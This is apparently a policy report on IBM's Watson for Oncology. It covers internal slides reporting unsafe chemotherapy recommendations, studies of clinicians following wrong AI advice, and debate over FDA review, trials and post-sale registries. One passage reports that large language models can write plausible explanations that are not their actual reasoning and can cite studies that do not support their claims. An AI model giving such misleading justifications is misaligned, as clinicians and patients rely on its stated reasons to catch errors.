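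### The 2017 slides

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Norden had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017, shortly before he left the company. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the fullest summary, Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, some of the program's advice conflicted with national treatment guidelines. According to the documents, much of the blame lay with the hypothetical cases that engineers had compiled and one or two doctors had used to train the program, and IBM had designed studies to produce favourable results.

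In one example, the program recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The drug's US label carried a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind, against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the unsafe recommendations arose while IBM was testing the system and did not reach actual patients. It also defended the hypothetical cases, saying that old records reflect old standards of care and that invented cases can cover a wider range of treatments. IBM said it had improved the software in response to feedback, with 11 releases over the previous year that added national guidelines for several cancers.

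The hospital's explanation may be correct for the bleeding patient, but it is harder to accept for all the examples, because KFF Health News' summary attributes them to customers as well as to IBM's medical specialists. Perhaps the customers were testing the program themselves.

No report of harm to a patient has come to light. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, wrote that no patients were harmed, but Healthcare Dive, describing the same STAT article, wrote only that none died. Even the narrower statement offers limited reassurance, because cancer patients often do badly on the right drug, and a doctor might never suspect that the wrong one was to blame in a particular case.

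Memorial Sloan Kettering also pointed out that the tool was meant to supplement the treating physician's judgment. The slides partly support that defence, since people with medical training had noticed the errors. But the bleeding case was easy to catch because the warning is on the drug's label. Kang's taxane recommendation was harder to catch, because only a doctor who knew when the drug is normally used would have questioned it. A hospital without an oncologist would have been much less likely to complain to IBM about a recommendation like that.

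### Experiments with wrong advice

The studies of Watson recorded what doctors did with its advice but did not establish when the advice was wrong. Researchers have tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice from other AI systems. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 US clinicians who look after hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians read descriptions of real cases, three alone and six with an AI that scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and decided whether to treat each patient for each condition. When the AI's predictions were inaccurate, clinicians who saw them made the right treatment decision 50 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for clinicians working without AI.

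Hiding the bad predictions, and telling clinicians that the model was deferring to them, recovered part of the loss. But those clinicians left more patients without a treatment they needed.

Doctors had better conditions for review in a smaller trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases, could use conventional references, and were free to ignore the suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Those who received correct suggestions scored an average of 84.9 percent. The researchers planted errors in the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases, and that group averaged 73.3 percent.

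Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

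These percentages cannot be applied directly to Watson. The researchers deliberately included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, and their participants worked alone on written cases or images. An oncologist choosing chemotherapy usually has more time and can ask colleagues. Watson also supplied journal articles, whereas the system in the respiratory study showed only scores. However, articles are little help when they concern a different kind of patient.

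The experiments suggest that qualified clinicians may miss a bad recommendation even when they are free to reject it. This concern applies least to the New Jersey breast specialists, who seldom changed their plans, and most to doctors like those at UB Songdo, who had little or no cancer training to help them judge the program's advice.

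## Should such software have to prove itself before sale?

If clinicians sometimes miss bad advice from software, someone else has to check for it. The law could require a maker to run a clinical trial before sale, submit the software to the FDA for a lighter review, or show that doctors can understand how it reaches its recommendations. The law could also rely on voluntary standards and on hospitals to report problems after sale.

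### Trials and parachutes

Pilar Ossorio, the professor of law and bioethics, thought IBM should have had to test Watson for Oncology before selling it because of its role in treating patients. "You should have to prove that there's safety and efficacy," she told STAT. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, told Bloomberg News in 2015 that tools like Watson should face the same regulation as medical devices, including clinical trials. Reshma Ramachandran, a physician who co-chaired a task force on the FDA at the National Physicians Alliance, asked for somewhat less, which an outside reviewer could provide without a trial. According to Fierce Healthcare, she wanted a "third-party check" and transparency until doctors understood how the algorithms worked.

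A company already selling its product has little reason to run a trial voluntarily. Yoon Sup Choi, the South Korean researcher, told STAT that a trial would be "too risky" for IBM. Hospitals were buying the program anyway, and a marginal result would have hurt the whole company. Shah (2017), in *The Oversimplification of Deregulation*, found a similar problem in the Cures Act. The government can bring exempt software back under regulation if the software is likely to cause serious harm, so developers have a reason not to look too closely for harm they would then have to disclose.

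Eric Topol, a genomics professor at the Scripps Research Institute, told Bloomberg that Watson did not need the kind of regulation that applies to traditional devices, because doctors make the final diagnosis. His own use of it was unusual, because he was looking for people with diseases that no one had identified before. When Watson recognised a known disease, he could cross that person off his list. He might lose a research subject if Watson was wrong, but a mistake about chemotherapy could seriously harm a patient. The generalists at UB Songdo also made the final decision, but they were poorly placed to notice such a mistake.

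Andrew Norden, who had just left IBM, argued that much accepted medical practice has never been tested in a randomised trial. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked STAT.

Parachutes don't need a trial because almost everyone who jumps without one dies and almost everyone who jumps with one lives, a difference too large and immediate for anything else to explain. Two chemotherapy regimens rarely differ so clearly. Both may help some patients and not others, and the difference in survival may be small and take years to appear. Doctors disagree most after a first treatment has failed, when they have the least evidence. Even Memorial Sloan Kettering's trainers had trouble deciding which treatments to mark green in such cases.

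Norden also called using the best information in medical decisions a "no-brainer." But nobody had established that Watson supplied the best information, or that doctors made better decisions with it. His remark appeared in print two or three months after he had shown colleagues the slides about the program's unsafe recommendations.

His argument about medical practice in general was stronger. An oncologist in Bangkok could call a colleague at Memorial Sloan Kettering for an opinion, and nobody would require a trial first. But the colleague could explain the advice, and a bad opinion would affect one patient, whereas a mistake in the program could affect every similar patient at more than 50 hospitals.

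### How large a trial?

The following illustration uses invented error rates. Suppose that oncologists working alone choose a seriously wrong treatment for 5 percent of their patients, and that the program would reduce this to 3 percent. Researchers assign patients at random to doctors who use the program or doctors who don't. A panel of specialists then judges each treatment without knowing which group the patient was in. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

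n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, which means that if the program made no difference, the trial would wrongly show a difference 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With error rates of 0.05 and 0.03, the trial would need about 1,500 patients per group, or 3,000 in all. The panel would expect to find about 75 serious errors in one group and 45 in the other.

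The number of patients needed depends heavily on the size of the benefit. Detecting a fall from 5 to 4 percent would take about 6,700 patients per group. But if generalists with no cancer training made serious errors for 20 percent of their patients and the program halved that rate, about 200 per group would be enough. The program's worth may therefore have been easiest to prove at a hospital like UB Songdo.

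Two complications would make the trial larger. Doctors who use the program for one patient may remember its advice when they treat the next, so researchers might have to assign whole hospitals, rather than individual patients, to use the program or go without it. Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information, and this could easily double the number of patients needed. The program also covered seven cancers by 2017, and it could give good advice on breast cancer but not on lung cancer. Testing it separately on each cancer would require close to seven trials.

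Even so, 3,000 patients is not an unreasonable number. Fifty hospitals could each enroll 60. At IBM's highest price of $1,000 per patient, using the program for 1,500 people would cost $1.5 million. If three specialists each spent 20 minutes on every case, the panel would need 3,000 hours. Data collection and staff would add to the cost, but the total would probably be far below the $60 million that MD Anderson spent on its Watson project. A small company would find such a study much harder to afford than IBM would.

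A more serious objection is that trials take time. Patients at hospitals without oncologists would have to wait for a program that might help them, and the software would keep changing during the trial. IBM reported 11 releases in about a year, so by the end of a trial hospitals might be using a rather different product from the one tested. A maker could partly deal with this by testing each new version on a fixed set of cases and repeating the trial only after a major change.

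It seems reasonable to require a trial that measures serious treatment errors before software that recommends chemotherapy can be sold. Proving that the software lengthens survival in every cancer would be much harder, and a law that demanded such proof might have kept even a useful program off the market.

### What FDA review would have added

Regulating Watson for Oncology as a device would not necessarily have produced such a trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched public databases for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Companies may have given the FDA studies that do not appear in those databases. Still,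 most of these devices evidently reached the market without the kind of evidence Caplan wanted.

FDA review has some value even without a clinical trial. A reviewer could have asked IBM where the rankings came from, how many of the training cases were hypothetical, and how the program handled warnings on drug labels. IBM's customers could have asked the same questions, but a hospital that wants an impressive new product may not press hard for answers.

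Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, wants the FDA to oversee all AI tools used in health care because little is known about how they affect doctors' decisions. He told Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb: FDA CDS AI classification 'at odds' with 21st Century Cures*, that companies should welcome this, since doctors and patients would trust products whose data the FDA had reviewed. A report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* also recommended wider FDA oversight and better tools for measuring whether AI works in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025).

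Shah proposed that the FDA set minimum safety standards and approve software before sale. As a reward, the first developer to win approval would get two or three years in which the agency approved no imitators. This exclusivity might have made a trial more attractive to IBM. But the FDA would have to decide what counts as an imitation, and Shah concedes that a rival could reach the same recommendations with a different algorithm.

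Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, thinks the agency already regulates too much. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), he argued that Congress meant to exempt software that informs clinicians without overriding their judgment. He thought the FDA's 2022 guidance went further than Congress intended, because it could classify a program as a device merely for combining several sources of data, or for producing analysis so good that clinicians were likely to accept it. He feared that companies would leave useful AI out of electronic medical record systems to keep the whole system from being classified as a device.

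Parts of this argument are persuasive. It would be perverse to regulate a program more strictly because it is more often right, and the statute does not mention the number of data sources. But it does mention reliance, so the FDA has good reason to consider how clinicians are likely to use the software. The fear about whole record systems seems exaggerated, because the Act exempts software function by function. Gottlieb calls for a return to the policies of 2017 to 2019, but he leaves out the FDA's 2017 draft, which was issued while he was commissioner and was stricter about independent review than the later versions.

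Gottlieb proposes letting makers skip premarket review if they meet FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then use evidence from actual use to verify that the software improved decisions. This is more than the Cures Act required of IBM. However, the FDA has no power to impose such criteria on software that is not a device, and Gottlieb does not explain where that power would come from. The 2026 guidance has since relaxed some of the rules he objected to, but it did not add such a requirement.

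### When the maker's intention decides

Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*, raised a different problem, which is that a company might qualify for the exemption simply by saying the right things. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The exemption depends on what the maker intends. The software does not have to succeed in explaining itself to doctors.
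2. The FDA can consider other evidence of intention, but in practice the maker's own statements usually settle the matter. Evidence that doctors misuse a product seldom changes the result, even if the maker knows about it.
3. A maker can therefore label its software for use under a doctor's supervision, tell doctors to verify the advice, and sell it without review.
4. Doctors may then rely on the software anyway. This would be "off-label" use, meaning use outside the maker's instructions, and the FDA cannot stop it.
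5. If a patient is injured, liability for off-label use generally falls on the doctor.

The first three steps fit Watson well, because IBM consistently told lawmakers that clinicians would not rely on such software alone. The fourth step needs a small correction, since the law on off-label use that Evans and Ossorio cite concerns devices, and exempt software is not a device. But this leaves the FDA with even less say over how doctors use the software. The fifth step is the least certain, and Evans and Ossorio leave open whether the Act frees makers from liability in practice.

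Vaidya (October 2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care providers were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The providers argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. That seems at least as true of exempt software, which no regulator has examined.

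Evans and Ossorio thought the FDA could close the gap without a new law. The agency would not have to accept a maker's stated intention if it could show that the software is so opaque that its users are unlikely to understand the basis of its advice. To show this, the FDA would need a standard, such as a limit on how many variables an explanation may contain. Alternatively, it could require developers to show the output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it makes any sense to them.

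A panel of doctors could have tested Watson for Oncology cheaply. Taewoo Kang in effect did this review alone, and the taxane recommendations did not make sense to him. But doctors can feel they understand an explanation that is wrong. The problem is worse with large language models, which can write a plausible reason for almost anything. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that such explanations are not the model's actual reasoning, and that a model may cite a real study that does not support its claim. A better test would include some deliberately bad recommendations and count how many the doctors reject. It should also use the doctors who will be using the software, since breast cancer specialists in New Jersey might catch errors that generalists in Mongolia would miss.

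Even a good test of this kind measures only whether doctors can judge the advice. Ossorio had told STAT that makers should prove safety and efficacy first, but in her paper with Evans she is more cautious about requiring proof before sale. They worry that strict rules would delay sophisticated software that learns from patients' outcomes. They add that nobody may know the right answer for patients with unusual combinations of traits until the software is in use and researchers can follow what happens. This argument is weaker for Watson for Oncology because it learned its trainers' preferences, which a panel of outside oncologists could have checked in advance.

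### Voluntary standards

The software industry proposed to regulate itself. On 30 August 2017 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include developers, insurers and clinical societies, released guidelines for software that posed medium risk and that the FDA did not review. The first of its three standards was transparency, according to *CDS Coalition lays out 3 standards for clinical decision support developers* in Becker's Hospital Review. Developers should, for example, disclose their software's limits. They should also give doctors enough time to reflect on a recommendation. Under the guidelines, the maker of software that substantially takes over a decision has a "heightened responsibility for validation", Healthcare Dive reported.

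In *Coalition finalizes guidelines for the design of medium risk clinical decision support*, the coalition's lawyers at Epstein Becker Green openly explained the motive for the guidelines: if companies regulated themselves well enough to avoid injuries, the FDA would be less likely to expand its own rules. That gives the industry as a whole a reason to follow the guidelines, but an individual company can ignore them without penalty. IBM had been selling its program for more than two years before they existed.

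The guidelines were also not an obvious fit for Watson for Oncology, because they were written for medium-risk software. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the coalition's general counsel, complained in December 2017 that the FDA's new draft guidance did not separate high-risk from low-risk software. Speaking for himself, he told MedCity News that software recommending specific chemotherapy was "at the risky end", because a patient might die if it was wrong.

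### Finding problems after sale

The Cures Act requires the government to publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software. The first, the FDA's *Report on Non-Device Software Functions* (2018), found more benefits than risks. It covered less than 20 months and counted studies regardless of their quality. The FDA interviewed four technology companies, a health technology society and a federal office, but no organisation that represented patients.

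In its section on decision support, the FDA cited a handful of studies, mostly about medication, and one adverse event, in which a dosage calculator used the wrong date of birth. The section does not mention Watson for Oncology, although STAT's article about the slides appeared during the period it covers. Finding only one adverse event is also poor evidence of safety because, as Evans and Ossorio pointed out, exempt software is outside the FDA's usual reporting system. They wanted makers to give up contract terms that stop customers from discussing faults. Such terms were common in contracts for electronic medical records, but none has come to light in IBM's contracts.

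Corso, Kim and colleagues write in *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that health systems know some of the decision support software they use falls under FDA regulation. They say vague rules and light enforcement let health systems keep using it. They call for a public register of such software, structured talks between industry and the FDA, and clearer guidance.

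A register would cost little, and its usefulness would depend on what makers had to put in it. An entry for Watson for Oncology could have stated how Memorial Sloan Kettering trained the program and that no trial had tested it. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (2026) argues for publishing validation data as well. Its example is NarxCare, which gives patients a proprietary opioid risk score and reached clinicians without premarket review. Patients have reportedly been unable to get pain treatment because of their scores.

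The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes that makers periodically retest their software on existing data and that health systems pool their results in registries to reveal harmful trends. Retesting would be useful for a program like Watson, because its advice could go out of date within a week. A registry could record what the program recommended, what the doctor chose and how the patient did.

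Such a registry would have the same weakness as the retrospective studies of Watson, because doctors often depart from the recommendation when a patient is frail. It would be better at exposing a gross error, such as a drug given despite a warning on its label, but only after some patients had received the drug.
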